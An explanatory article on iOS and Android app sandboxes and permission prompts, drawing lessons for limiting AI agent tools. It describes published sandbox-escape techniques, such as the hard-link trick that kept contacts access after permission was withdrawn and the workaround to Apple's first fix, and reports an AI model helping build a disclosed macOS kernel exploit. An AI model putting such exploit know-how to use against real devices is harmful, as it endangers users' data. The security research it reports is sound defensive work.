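# App sandboxing and permission prompts on phones, and what the record implies for AI agent tools

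## What a sandbox and a permission prompt each do

An application sandbox is a set of limits on what a program can reach, which the operating system enforces regardless of what the program or its user does. A permission prompt is a dialog that asks the user whether to allow a program access to something. Apple's iOS and Google's Android, which run nearly all smartphones, put every app from an outside developer in a sandbox and also use prompts. Windows, macOS and Linux were originally built without such a sandbox, so a program could mostly do whatever the person who started it could do. When Microsoft set out to change this with Windows Vista, it relied heavily on a prompt.

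The difference between a sandbox and a permission prompt matters again to people who build AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands, edits files and calls other software on someone's behalf. An agent on a personal computer can start out able to do everything its user can, so its makers have to choose how tightly to limit it and how often it should ask the user for permission. Phones provide nearly two decades of evidence on both choices.

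### How a computer decides who may open a file

The kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that directly controls memory and hardware. A running program, called a process, cannot read the disk by itself. It makes a system call, which asks the kernel to read the file, and the kernel checks whether the process is allowed to have the file before returning the data or an error. Much of computer security depends on the information the kernel uses in that check.

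On Unix systems, such as Linux and macOS, the kernel uses ownership to decide whether a process may access a file. Each file carries the number of the account that owns it and a few settings for who else may read or change it. Each process carries the number of the account that started it. When a process tries to access a file, the kernel compares the two numbers, checks the settings, and allows or refuses the call.

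A program that opens a file on Unix presents no credential for that particular file. It can open the file merely because of who started the program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone allowed through.

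Ownership rules of this sort are discretionary access control (DAC). The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines discretionary controls as those that the creator of an object may change. A process that owns a file can open it to every other account on the machine, either deliberately or through a programmer's mistake. Under mandatory access control (MAC), the system's makers write the rules, and neither users nor programs can change them. Both kinds of control can apply to the same request. For example, DAC lets an app make its own file readable by everyone, but a mandatory rule may still keep other apps from reading it. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that Android uses both. Even a process running as root, the Unix administrator account that can often override ordinary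 permissions, remains subject to Android's mandatory policy.

### One photo editor on two machines

Suppose that in 2007 someone downloads a malicious free photo editor to a Windows PC. The editor crops and brightens photos as expected, but it also reads the tax returns in the documents folder, copies saved mail and encrypts the family photographs for ransom. It can do all this without exploiting a flaw in Windows. Mayrhofer and colleagues observe that ransomware does not break a desktop system's security model if it rewrites only files that its user could rewrite.

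Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, made the same argument with Solitaire. The card game only has to draw in its window, receive clicks and write a score to one file. On Windows, Unix and the Macintosh, it could also delete any file its user could delete, search the user's email and install a back door. Nick Kralevich (2017) of Google's Android security team said in a conference talk, *Honey, I Shrunk the Attack Surface*, that desktop systems in 2007 made no distinction between what an application could do and what its user could do. He thought this was still mostly true ten years later. Most Windows users also had more power than they needed. Johansson, in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, put the share who ran with administrative privileges at over 90 percent, so the photo editor could usually have tampered with Windows itself.

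On a phone, the editor can't open the mail app's database. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app gets its own home directory and can reach information outside it only through services the system explicitly provides. Android similarly gives each app its own user ID, so the Unix ownership check treats two apps as different users. When the editor tries to open the database, the call fails without showing a dialog, so nobody can persuade the phone's owner to allow it.

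The editor still has to get a photo, and how it does so affects how much access it needs. In the Solitaire paper, Miller and colleagues compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to the program `cp`, which must then open the files itself. Since the user might type any name, `cp` needs authority over every file the user has. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files first and passes the open connections to `cat`, which could do its job with no other access. In practice, Unix ran both programs with the user's full authority.

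A system picker on a phone works the way `cat` does. The operating system shows the photo library, and the owner's tap on a picture both selects it and gives the app access to that picture alone.

Even in a sandbox, an editor with a network connection can upload every picture its user opens in it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Confinement is a much stronger guarantee than an ordinary phone sandbox gives.

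### What the prompt changes

Vista addressed the administrator problem with User Account Control (UAC). Administrators worked with a standard user's rights until a task needed more, and then a prompt appeared. According to Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?*, if the administrator approved, the task started by default with the administrator's full access token, which gave it all of an administrator's powers at once.

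Standard rights stop a process from modifying system files or loading a device driver, according to Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, a February 2007 post by the engineer Mark Russinovich. They also keep one user's programs out of another user's data. But a photo editor doesn't need any of those powers to steal one person's photographs. With standard rights, it can take every file that person owns without triggering a prompt. If it asks for more rights, for example during installation, when people expect a prompt, a single approval gives it control of the whole machine. Microsoft's *Very informative UAC blog post from Mark Russinovich* repeats his warning that UAC elevations do not "define new Windows security boundaries".

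If the editor on a phone asks for the whole photo library and the owner agrees, it gets the library but still cannot open the mail or the bank app's files. If the owner refuses, it can still use only its own directory. The dialog looks much like Vista's, but the sandbox has already limited the harm either answer can do. Mayrhofer and colleagues conclude that nobody can trick a phone's owner into handing one app's data to another, because the owner's consent alone is not enough to release the data.

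That is a little too strong for Android. The same paper lists special access permissions, such as device administration and reading other apps' notifications, that a user can't grant through a prompt but can switch on in the settings. It also mentions that apps abused Android's accessibility services, which required the user's consent. A swindler can therefore talk a victim through the settings menu, though the sandbox still limits what persuasion can achieve and makes it slower.

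A permission prompt is much like what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access. The rule introduces an opportunity for human judgment so that abuse "is discouraged", which makes its effect depend on the person. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that too many prompts make people blind to them, and they say Android moved its requests from installation to first use because users were not equipped to judge them at installation.

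A system that sandboxes programs still needs prompts, because somebody has to widen the limits when a program has a legitimate need. Miller and colleagues point out that a Solitaire with no authority at all could not even save its score to a file the player picked. But a system that widens the limits piece by piece risks what they call a "torrent" of security dialogs. Pickers avoid some of these dialogs, but not all of them.

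### Two old principles and a new subject

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper apply to the photo editor. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the task requires. Fail-safe defaults means that access should be denied unless someone has granted it. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

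Desktop systems did apply these principles between people. Alice's account could not read Bob's private files unless Bob allowed it. But the programs Alice ran could read her own files by default. According to Microsoft's *Leaving the Administrator Behind*, malware running in a user's context had full access to anything that access control lists did not explicitly deny it.

The problem, then, was which entity received the authorizations. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorizations. On a desktop, the principal was the person at the keyboard. Android's designers made the app a principal as well. Mayrhofer and colleagues give "Applications are security principals" as the last of five rules that sum up the system, and explain that Android does not treat apps as "fully authorized agents for user actions".

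This rule belongs to a wider scheme called multi-party consent, in which the user, the platform and the app's developer must all agree to an action. For a picture to move from one app to another, the first app's developer must have offered sharing, the user must choose where the picture goes, the second app must accept it, and Android must ensure that nothing else is transferred. The platform exercises control through mandatory rules, apps through discretionary ones, and users by granting permissions.

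Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge that, at first glance, the scheme gives users less power over their devices than they have on a desktop. A user cannot simply open an app's private files, even for a good reason. Their paper is about the best source available on what the designers intended and how the parts fit together. But Google employed all four authors, so independent measurements are better evidence of whether the design reduced harm.

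### Four claims that evidence can test

"Phone sandboxing worked" can mean at least four things:

1. fewer devices end up compromised;
2. each malicious app does less harm;
3. attackers have to spend more;
4. users have fewer security decisions to make.

Other protections that came to phones along with the sandbox can also produce every one of these results. Kralevich recounts that the first commercial Android phone, the HTC Dream of October 2008, had a central app store, a sandbox and a memory-safe programming language. His diagram of Android's defenses puts the sandbox last, after the store, the warnings about unknown sources and several scanning steps. App review might have kept the photo editor out of the store. Code signing, a cryptographic seal that ties an app to its developer, prevents a third party from adding the malicious code to another developer's honest editor. A fast update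 fixes the flaw that the editor would have used to escape the sandbox.

Counts of infected phones and computers test the claim about compromised devices. This is the result most people care about, but it is also the hardest one in which to isolate the sandbox's effect, because anything else that keeps bad software off a phone also lowers the count. The count can also understate the sandbox's effect, since an editor confined to its own directory may still be counted as an infection even though it has stolen nothing.

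Harm per malicious app is easier to measure. Researchers can examine what captured malware reached, or test whether an app inside the sandbox could have used a known vulnerability. The vulnerability test best isolates the sandbox's effect because the app store, signing and update speed don't affect the result. Even then, it can be hard to tell which protection deserves credit. Kralevich describes a 2017 flaw in Linux's code for DCCP, a networking protocol, that let a local program take over a machine. Android's common kernels did not include that code, and Android's mandatory access rules would have kept apps from reaching it anyway.

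The evidence on attackers' costs is the prices that buyers pay for working exploits, the prizes at hacking contests, and the number of separate flaws that an attack has to chain together. Prices also depend on demand and on other defenses, such as randomized memory layouts, which make a bug harder to exploit with or without a sandbox. Prices provide little evidence about the photo editor, because its developer works within the rules and never has to buy an exploit.

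Experiments on users and records of how they answer prompts are relevant to the claim that phones leave users fewer decisions. Taken literally, the claim may well be false, because phones ask before giving apps access to location, contacts and the camera, which desktop programs in 2007 often used without asking. A more defensible version is that phones leave users fewer decisions in which a single wrong answer loses everything. Testing that version requires counting the prompts and establishing what each approval gives access to.

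Some comparisons isolate the sandbox's effect from those of store review and code signing better than comparing phones with PCs does. One compares the same system before and after a change to its sandbox rules, while the store and code signing stay the same. Another looks at Android apps from outside the official store, which run in the sandbox but haven't gone through that store's review, though people who install such apps probably differ from those who never do. On iPhones, the effects can't be fully separated because part of the sandbox relies on code signing. Apple grants apps specific abilities through entitlements, which are signed statements attached to the app.

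## How iOS confines an app, and what analysis of its rules found

Suppose the malicious photo editor gets past Apple's review and someone installs it on an iPhone. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, iOS runs the editor only if it is signed with an Apple-issued certificate, and Apple verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one. At launch, iOS also checks each library the editor links to and allows only those that ship with iOS or come from the editor's own developer team.

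A valid signature usually means that Apple has reviewed the app, though the editor could still be harmful. Outside the EU, apps have to come from the App Store, where Apple reviews them, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. The main exception is in-house software that companies sign for their own employees.

The signature also contains the editor's entitlements, stored as pairs of names and values. Deshotels, Deaconescu and colleagues explain in *SandScout*, their 2016 study of the iOS sandbox, that Apple gives each developer a certificate that determines which entitlements they may use. Changing an entitlement after signing invalidates the signature, so the app won't run.

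The kernel then confines the editor with a sandbox profile, a list of rules for what a process may do. Every third-party app gets the same profile, called "container". A kernel extension enforces it through TrustedBSD, a framework for adding mandatory access control to Unix kernels. Whenever the editor makes a system call, such as one to open a file, the extension checks the request against the profile before the kernel carries it out.

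On an iPhone, Apple runs all third-party apps and most of the system's own processes as a single unprivileged user called "mobile", which also owns most of the system's files. The ordinary Unix ownership check therefore does little to keep the photo editor and a banking app apart, so the profile has to separate them.

### How the kernel reads a rule

Apple writes its profiles in a language derived from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. A rule names an operation, such as reading a file, and a decision to allow or deny it. Most rules also have filters, which are conditions on the request. Here is an invented example:

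```
(allow file-read*
  (require-all
    (subpath "/Shared/Recipes")
    (require-not (literal "/Shared/Recipes/drafts.txt"))
    (require-entitlement "example.recipe-reader")))
```

This rule lets a process read anything in the recipes folder except the drafts file if the app's signature includes the entitlement `example.recipe-reader`. If the photo editor lacks the entitlement, the rule doesn't match, and the kernel applies the profile's default, which for the container profile is to deny. *SandBlaster* (Deaconescu, Deshotels and colleagues, 2016) found that 103 of the 121 profiles built into iOS 9.3.1 denied by default. It also found that the number of operations a profile could control grew from 88 in iOS 6 to 125 in iOS 9.3.

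The example shows why the sandbox depends on code signing. If the editor could write its own entitlements, it could satisfy any rule that required one.

Entitlements are fixed once a developer signs an app, but some permissions have to change while the app is running. For these, iOS uses sandbox extensions, which a system process can grant to an app and later withdraw. An app needs one to access its private directory, called its app container. iOS gives this directory a random name at installation, so a profile that all apps share can't list it in advance. Deshotels and colleagues found that the rules allowing access to app directories require an extension instead.

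A system picker can use the same mechanism. When the phone's owner chooses a document, a system process can issue the editor an extension for only that document.

An app gets much of what it needs from system services rather than files. To get the phone's location, for instance, it has to send a message to a daemon, a background process that belongs to the system. The container profile controls which of these services the app may contact. The daemon can then apply its own checks, based on the app's entitlements and the user's privacy settings.

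A bug in any service that apps can contact may give an app that service's privileges. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) describes one such service, `mediaserverd`, which handled media and access to sensors in older versions of iOS. Sandboxed apps could reach several of its interfaces. In iOS 17, Apple split `mediaserverd` into smaller services with fewer privileges.

### One profile for every app

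Many of Apple's own apps and daemons have a profile tailored to their work. Third-party apps share the container profile, which has to suit games, banking apps and photo editors. Deshotels and colleagues describe it as the largest and most complex of the 117 profiles in iOS 9.0.2.

Because third-party apps share a profile, Apple has only one set of rules to maintain for them, and a careless or dishonest developer can't choose a weaker one. But a shared profile fits poorly with least privilege. Unless a rule requires an entitlement or an extension, it gives every app the access that any app might need, and any app can exploit a mistake in it.

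Access can also depend on the user's privacy choices, which are recorded by a system Apple calls Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC). Its daemon, `tccd`, can grant sandbox extensions. If the photo editor asks for the user's contacts and the user agrees, the editor receives an extension called `AddressBook`, and the profile's rule for the address book starts to match. If the user refuses, the rule doesn't match and the kernel blocks access to the database.

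On iOS, the permission prompt and the sandbox are parts of one mechanism. The owner's answer to the prompt determines whether a condition in a sandbox rule is met, but Apple decides in advance what the rule lets the app access. A badly written rule can therefore give an app more access than the owner agreed to, as happened with contacts.

### From root to the sandbox

The first iPhone had much weaker limits. eWeek reported that its programs, including the Safari browser, the mail client and the calculator, ran with full root privileges. A vulnerability in any of them could let an attacker take over the whole phone. In *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone*, Miller, Honoroff and Mason (2007) examined the device within three weeks of its release and noted that much of its claimed security relied on restricting what the phone could run.

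Firmware 1.1.3 moved most of the major apps to the "mobile" account, according to Cult of Mac. Charlie Miller, one of the three researchers, thought this was better than running everything as root. But the apps still shared an account, so an attacker who compromised one could reach the others. Third-party apps still share that account today, which is why the later sandbox matters so much.

It is less clear when Apple made the sandbox compulsory for outside apps. Deaconescu and colleagues trace stored profiles back to iOS 2, the 2008 release that introduced the App Store. The sandbox machinery therefore existed when outside developers arrived, but that doesn't prove every app had to run under it from the start. Deshotels and colleagues cite a study of the container profile in iOS 4, so that shared profile was in use by then.

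### What researchers found in the rules

Apple doesn't publish the container profile or document its language, and iPhones store the rules in a compiled form that people can't read. In that form, the rules for each operation are a graph. Each node tests one filter and leads to another test or a final "allow" or "deny", depending on whether the filter matches. Earlier tools could extract the graphs, but the graphs were far too large to check by hand. In iOS 7.1.2, the container profile's graph for reading file data alone had 507 nodes and 1,009 connections.

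SandBlaster turns the graphs back into rules by working out which logical condition would have produced each pair of exits. If a match leads to "allow" and a failure leads to another test, for example, the original rule must have joined the two tests with "or". The tool works on the firmware files that Apple offers for download, so it doesn't need a phone. It did need decryption keys that other reverse engineers had leaked. Deaconescu and colleagues used it to recover all the built-in profiles for iOS 7, 8 and 9.

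SandScout then searched the recovered rules for mistakes. Deshotels and colleagues translated the container profile of iOS 9.0.2 into 1,520 facts in Prolog, a programming language for logical queries. They wrote three queries, each to find rules that broke a security requirement. They then built an iOS app to test the suspicious file paths on a real device, because a rule that looks dangerous may only allow access to a file that is empty or doesn't exist.

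| What the query looked for | Facts matched | Facts that led to an attack | File paths attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside apps with full write access to system files | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Apps reading system files in the user's area without special permission | 39 | 3 | 2 |
| Apps able to pass data to each other through system files | 20 | 8 | 4 |

The results led to seven classes of attack, all of which worked on an unmodified iPod Touch running iOS 9.3.1, then the newest version. Without asking for location access, the photo editor could have read the places its owner had searched for in Apple Maps. It could also have read the owner's name and the titles of their iTunes purchases, and learned from the dates on system folders when the owner took each photo. iOS sometimes kept drafts of text messages in folders named after the recipient's phone number, so an app could check whether the owner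 was writing to a particular person.

Other attacks damaged the phone or helped apps cooperate in secret. A malicious app could fill the storage at about 100 megabytes per second, and uninstalling the app didn't free the space. It could also replace the contacts database with a folder of the same name, which left the owner with an empty contact list and unable to save new contacts. Deshotels and colleagues point out that a criminal could demand a ransom after either attack, since the app could undo the damage after payment.

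The attack on contacts is the most instructive because it defeated the owner's decision at a prompt. The `AddressBook` extension gave an app full write access to the contacts database's folder. With this access, the app could create a hard link, a second name for the same file, elsewhere on the phone. The link still worked if the owner later withdrew permission. The app could also put the link where other apps could use it, including apps the owner had never allowed to see contacts.

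Apple first tried to fix this in iOS 9.1 by adding a sandbox operation for creating hard links and barring apps from linking to files in the address book's folder. The researchers got around the rule by moving the folder elsewhere, making the links and moving the folder back. Links made before the update also seemed to survive it. Apple then told the researchers it planned to move address book access out of the app's own process. That would be a more thorough fix, because the app would never open the database and so would have nothing to link to.

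iOS 10 included fixes for most of the other vulnerabilities, though the researchers hadn't yet been able to verify those fixes. Apple planned to monitor App Store apps for the same behavior until the remaining gaps in the sandbox were fixed.

Analysis of this kind can show that rules are too loose, but not how much harm the sandbox prevents, because it doesn't count malicious apps or measure what they would have taken without the rules. Counting flaws is also a poor way to compare phones with desktops, because a desktop program could read its user's files without exploiting any flaw.

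Some of these results are reassuring about the sandbox. All seven classes involved system files, and the rules for apps' private directories consistently required an extension. But the queries targeted system files, so they didn't thoroughly test the barrier between apps. They also left out the rules for contacting system services, where a flaw could be just as serious. The study examined iOS 9, so it is evidence of how such rules go wrong but little evidence of which gaps exist in current versions.

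### Protecting the kernel that enforces the rules

Even a perfect profile fails if an attacker takes over the kernel, since the kernel does the checking. Apple's kernel, XNU, is particularly exposed to takeover. Steffin and Classen explain that it keeps nearly all system functions in one privileged area, so a bug in a single driver can compromise everything. Apple has responded by moving some sensitive jobs out of the kernel's reach and making the kernel harder to take over.

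An older protection, Kernel Integrity Protection, stops changes to the kernel's code. Once the phone has started, the memory hardware blocks writes to the region that holds this code, according to Apple's *Operating system integrity*. An attacker may still be able to change the kernel's data. The most valuable data include the page tables, which determine where each program's memory is and whether the processor may write to it or run it as code.

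In 2023, Apple introduced the Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM) for devices with an A15 or M2 chip or later. It runs with more privilege than the kernel and has sole control over the page tables. It assigns a type to each block of physical memory and rejects requests that break the rules for that type. An attacker who controls the kernel can request that the monitor make protected memory writable, but can't make the change directly.

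SPTM's companion, the Trusted Execution Monitor (TXM), checks code signatures and entitlements. This matters for the sandbox because an attacker in the kernel could otherwise approve unsigned code or give an app entitlements that Apple never granted. SPTM prevents the kernel from mapping TXM's memory, so the attacker can't simply rewrite TXM's decisions. Apple gives TXM less privilege than SPTM, so breaking into TXM shouldn't automatically defeat SPTM.

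Newer chips add exclaves, isolated components that handle sensitive resources such as sensors. *Apple Exclaves* notes that they aren't active on processors older than the A18 and M4. To see what exclaves might improve, Steffin and Classen examined the dot that iOS shows when an app uses the microphone or camera. On a jailbroken iPhone 8 running iOS 16, which has no exclaves, they turned the dot off with a short script in the `mediaserverd` daemon. On newer phones, an exclave appears to control the dot, so compromising the daemon or even the kernel should no longer be enough to hide a recording. They infer this from names and interfaces in the software and haven't confirmed every step.

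They conclude that the changes improve security and that a kernel compromise no longer gives an attacker total control. But they had to reverse-engineer most of the system, left parts of SPTM's logic unexamined, and call for a full security analysis. Apple is still changing the design. *Beyond XNU*, a 2026 RECON conference talk, describes security functions as increasingly moving out of XNU.

These monitors probably don't protect the sandbox's file rules. The TXM functions that Steffin and Classen list handle things like signatures, developer profiles and entitlements, and none of them evaluates a sandbox profile. If the kernel still evaluates these profiles, an attacker who controls it could skip the check and read other apps' files, even though they couldn't forge an entitlement. It is therefore still essential to prevent attackers from taking over the kernel.

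Apple's main recent defense against memory corruption, in which a bug lets an attacker read or overwrite memory that a program shouldn't touch, is Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). It protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple announced it on September 9, 2025, and Privacy Guides' *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS* (2025) describes the announcement as the most relevant news of the iPhone 17 launch for people at high risk.

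MIE has two main parts. Secure allocators, which assign memory to programs, keep different types of data apart so that an attacker can't easily make one overlap another. The hardware then protects smaller pieces of memory with secret tags, and a program must supply the right tag each time it uses a piece. If it runs past the end of one piece into the next, the tags differ and the processor blocks the access. The system also changes the tag when it reuses memory, so an old reference stops working. Further measures keep attackers from discovering the tags.

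Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* reports that the company's own attack team tried to adapt real exploit chains to the new system, and shows the results for six. The team couldn't rebuild any of the chains, even by swapping in new bugs. This is encouraging, but Apple chose the chains and judged the outcome. Apple also acknowledges that some kinds of bug survive, such as an overflow that stays within a single piece of memory.

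Calif, an outside security research company, has since bypassed MIE on a Mac. It found the bugs on April 25, 2026, and had a working exploit for macOS 26.4.1 by May 1. The exploit combined two vulnerabilities and gave an ordinary local user full root access on an M5 machine with kernel MIE turned on. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, identified bugs and helped with the exploit, and human experts helped get past MIE. Calif withheld the technical details until Apple could release a fix, so other researchers had little in its announcement to check.

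The result doesn't carry over directly to an iPhone. Calif's attack started from a normal user account, but a malicious app on a phone starts inside the container profile and may not be able to reach the same kernel code. Macs are also designed to run any code, so Apple doesn't use SPTM there to enforce signatures as it does on iOS. Still, a small team took about a week to get through the protection that Apple had spent five years developing.

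## How Android gives each app its own user ID

Third-party apps on an iPhone share one Unix account, so Apple's sandbox profile has to keep them apart. Android separates apps largely by giving each one its own user ID (UID). Linux, the kernel Android runs on, uses these numbers to keep one person's files separate from another's. A phone usually has one owner, so Android's designers used UIDs to separate programs. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, part of the documentation for Google's public release of Android, calls the result "simple, auditable, and based on decades-old UNIX-style user separation".

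### From installation to a refused file request

Suppose someone installs the malicious photo editor on an Android phone that already has a banking app. When the package manager installed the banking app, it gave the app UID 10087. It now gives the editor UID 10112. Mayrhofer and colleagues put the range for app UIDs at 10000 to 19999. Each app gets a private directory that belongs to its UID, so an app has to keep the same UID across updates or it would lose access to its own files.

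Since Android 4, Android has also used UIDs to separate people who share a device. It reserves a block of 100,000 UIDs for each person, so the editor runs as UID 1010112 for the person with account number 10. The kernel therefore isolates different people's copies of the editor from each other, as it would two different apps.

When the phone's owner taps the editor's icon, Android copies a process called the zygote, which already has the system's runtime loaded. Making such a copy is called forking. The zygote normally runs as root, and comments in the Android 9 source, which code.yawk.at reproduces, warn that the copy keeps all of root's special powers. It has to give them up before any of the editor's code runs. In the current source from the Android Open Source Project, the copy does the following, in this order:

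1. It sets up its own view of storage, which can leave out other apps' data directories.
2. It joins the Linux groups that Android has chosen for the app and accepts limits on resources.
3. It takes the app's main group ID.
4. It installs a filter on the system calls it may make.
5. It changes its UID from root's to the app's.
6. It drops its remaining special powers and takes a label from SELinux, Android's system for mandatory access control.

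The process must install the filter before changing its UID because only a privileged process can install it this way. The filter must therefore permit the privileged calls that the process still needs for later steps, as stated in a code comment. The editor can attempt those calls too, but the kernel will normally refuse them once the process is no longer root.

If the kernel rejects the change of UID or main group, the current code calls a failure handler. But in the early Android 1.6 source kept by Replicant, a free-software version of Android, a process that failed to set its groups logged a warning and continued.

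Once it is running, the editor tries to open the bank's database:

```
process:    photo editor, UID 10112
request:    open /data/data/com.example.bank/accounts.db
directory:  com.example.bank, owner UID 10087, mode 700
result:     permission denied
```

The three digits of the mode set the rights of the directory's owner, its group and everyone else. Here they give the owner full access and everyone else none. The editor's user ID, 10112, doesn't match the owner's, 10087, and the editor isn't in the directory's group, so the kernel applies the last digit and refuses access. If the process hid other apps' directories in step 1, the bank's path doesn't exist for the editor.

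Android refuses the request whether or not the editor is known to be malicious. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that an app needs no vetting to run in the sandbox, so an editor downloaded from a website gets a UID just like one from Google Play. By design, the request fails if the kernel works correctly and the bank's app hasn't opened its files to others. Finding out how often both conditions hold on real phones, and how much theft the rule prevents, would require measurement.

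### Why the check also binds native code

Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that Android intentionally avoids relying on barriers within a process to confine apps, and that developers may write apps in any language. Most early Android apps were written in Java and ran in a virtual machine, a program that executes their code. Google could have tried to confine apps inside that virtual machine.

The photo editor might include native code, compiled directly for the phone's processor, to apply its filters quickly. Native code can overwrite any writable memory in its own process, so it could tamper with a check that the virtual machine makes there. But the kernel stores the process's UID in memory that the app can't write to. Native code has to make a system call to open a file, just as Java code does, and the kernel applies the same ownership check to both.

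Under this arrangement, all code in a process has the same authority. An advertising library in the editor can read every picture the editor can. If a malicious image exploits a bug in the native filter code, the attacker gets the editor's UID and all its permissions.

Developers can reduce this risk by moving dangerous work into an isolated process, which has no Android permissions and can contact only two system services. Chrome renders web pages this way, so an attacker who takes over the rendering code still has to escape the isolated process to reach Chrome's own data.

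### How apps ask for what they can't open

An app that could use only its own directory would be of little use. To get the phone's location, the editor has to send a request to the location service, which runs in another process. The request goes through Binder, Android's channel for messages between processes, which has its own kernel driver.

When the editor sends its request, the driver attaches the number 10112. The location service then checks with the permissions service whether 10112 has permission to use location. If the editor never declared that permission, it typically gets a security exception, an error that the programmer has to handle, according to the Android Open Source Project's *App security*.

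The location service can trust the sender's UID because the kernel supplies it. The sender can't forge it, according to an unofficial guide to Android's source by aospbooks. However, the Binder driver used to look up the sending process's identity when it delivered a message, which could return the wrong UID if that identity changed at the same moment. Kjos (2021), in *BACKPORT*, changed the driver to use the identity it recorded when the process first opened Binder. Kjos traced the problem back to the original addition of the driver to Linux.

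A correct UID is useful only if the service itself checks it, because an app can write its own Binder messages and skip any checks in the library code in its own process. Yuan, in *[CDM] Check if it's system UID for hidden Perm Sync APIs*, added a missing check to functions that synchronize permissions with companion devices, so they now reject any caller whose UID isn't the system's.

In *Check same uid for permission and app-op*, Moltmann found a subtler mistake in how Android's permission checker handled a single request. It tested the app's permission against one UID and a related setting against the UID of the current caller. If a service had cleared the caller's identity, the second test often checked the system server, the powerful process that runs many of Android's services. Such an error can produce a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using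 it for someone else. The fix used the same UID for both tests.

An app can also use part of another app. *Google Android* (2009), an early review of the system's security, gives the example of a contacts app that opens the SMS app's message editor. The editor runs with the SMS app's UID, so it can send texts and read that app's files. The contacts app can do neither, even though it opened the editor. An app can also give another app access to a single item of data while keeping the rest of its directory closed.

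### Permissions that the kernel checks

Android's location service checks an app's permissions, but no such service checks them when an app opens a network connection, because the app does that by making a system call. For resources like this, Android turns the permission into membership of a Linux group. Groups originally let several people share files without opening them to everyone.

No Starch Press' *Android Security Internals* lists "paranoid networking" among the features that Google added to Linux for Android. It allows only processes in a particular group to open internet connections. An app with Android's INTERNET permission joins that group when its process starts. Another group, called "wakelock", lets its members stop the phone from going to sleep.

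Group membership suits permissions that Android decides at installation, because a process gets its groups before the app's code runs and can't add more by itself later. Android grants the INTERNET permission at installation, so the photo editor can send pictures to its maker without asking the user for network access.

### Who has to agree

Only some permissions depend on the user's answer to a prompt. Mayrhofer and colleagues divide them into five classes:

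| Class | How an app gets the permission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Android grants it at installation | Internet access |
| Runtime | The user agrees to a prompt | Location |
| Special access | The user switches it on in the settings | Reading other apps' notifications |
| Privileged | The phone's maker approves it for an app that comes with the phone | Carrier billing |
| Signature | Android grants it if the app has the same signing key as the component that defined it | Configuring the network |

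The classes are part of Android's rule of multi-party consent, which lets the user, the developer or the platform veto an action. By default, where data is stored determines who controls it. Users control shared storage, apps control their private directories and memory, and the platform controls its own records, such as the list of permissions it has granted. The party in control still needs the others' consent to use the data.

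Developers give or withhold consent through the code they sign. For example, a debugger can read and change another program's memory, but Android lets an outside process debug a banking app only if the bank's developer has marked the app as debuggable. The phone's owner can't overrule that choice by tapping a button.

The platform's position is more awkward because it is one of the three parties and also enforces the agreement. Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the platform, viewed as a single entity, can reach all the data and processes on the phone. They prefer to view it as many components that the kernel keeps apart. For instance, a media decoder working for an app can't directly open resources that the user hasn't allowed. This separation addresses the risk of a bug in one component, but it doesn't restrain Google or the phone's maker, who write the rules for all of them.

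According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, Android's rules grew out of practical experience. Google did not start with multi-party consent and build the system from it, and their paper offers only an incomplete formal version of the rules. Multi-party consent is therefore a good summary of what Android's checks are meant to achieve, but it should not be treated as a proven property of the system.

### Where user IDs alone fell short

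The oldest weakness came from discretionary access control, which let an app make its own files readable by others. A careless developer could create a banking app's database with `MODE_WORLD_READABLE`. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute warns in its coding rules that any app could then read the data. The app's directory gave limited protection because its mode was 751. The final 1 let other apps pass through the directory without listing its contents, so an app that knew or guessed the name of a world-readable file could open it. The Android Open Source Project reports that malware often exploited this weakness to target apps with sensitive data, such as email clients.

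Google closed the gap in stages. According to SEI, it first discouraged the setting, then made using it raise an error from Android 7.0 onward. It also changed the directory's default mode to 700, though an app could still change it back. Android 9 put each app under its own mandatory SELinux rules, which prevent an app from opening its data to every other app.

These stricter rules depend on the Android version the developer declares the app was built for. An app that declares an older version can keep the older behavior so that it doesn't break. Google Play now requires new apps and updates to declare a recent version, but apps from elsewhere don't have to. Part of the protection against careless developers therefore comes from a store's policy, even though the operating system enforces the rules.

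Root, which has UID 0, was a more dangerous gap. An attacker who took over one root process could open both the bank's directory and the photo editor's. Kralevich describes root on early Android as unconstrained and a target for attack. Android 5.0 applied SELinux to every process, including root processes, and Google removed most of root's special powers, such as loading new code into the kernel.

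As on an iPhone, an attacker who controls the kernel can still get past these checks. Since Android 8.0, every app has run with a filter that blocks some system calls, which leaves less kernel code for an attacker to reach and try to exploit. Kralevich's plan for this filter, shortly before that release, would have cut the calls available on 64-bit ARM phones from 271 to 198. The number of remaining calls doesn't measure how many exploitable bugs lie behind them.

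Some system services had too much power even without running as root. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that processes with the system's own UID were exempt from Android's permission checks. Another service, mediaserver, played audio and video and handled the camera. Google designed it to be contained, but its powers grew as Google added features. In 2015, researchers disclosed the Stagefright bugs in its code for reading media files, which meant an attacker could use a malicious file to attack a process with access to much more than that file.

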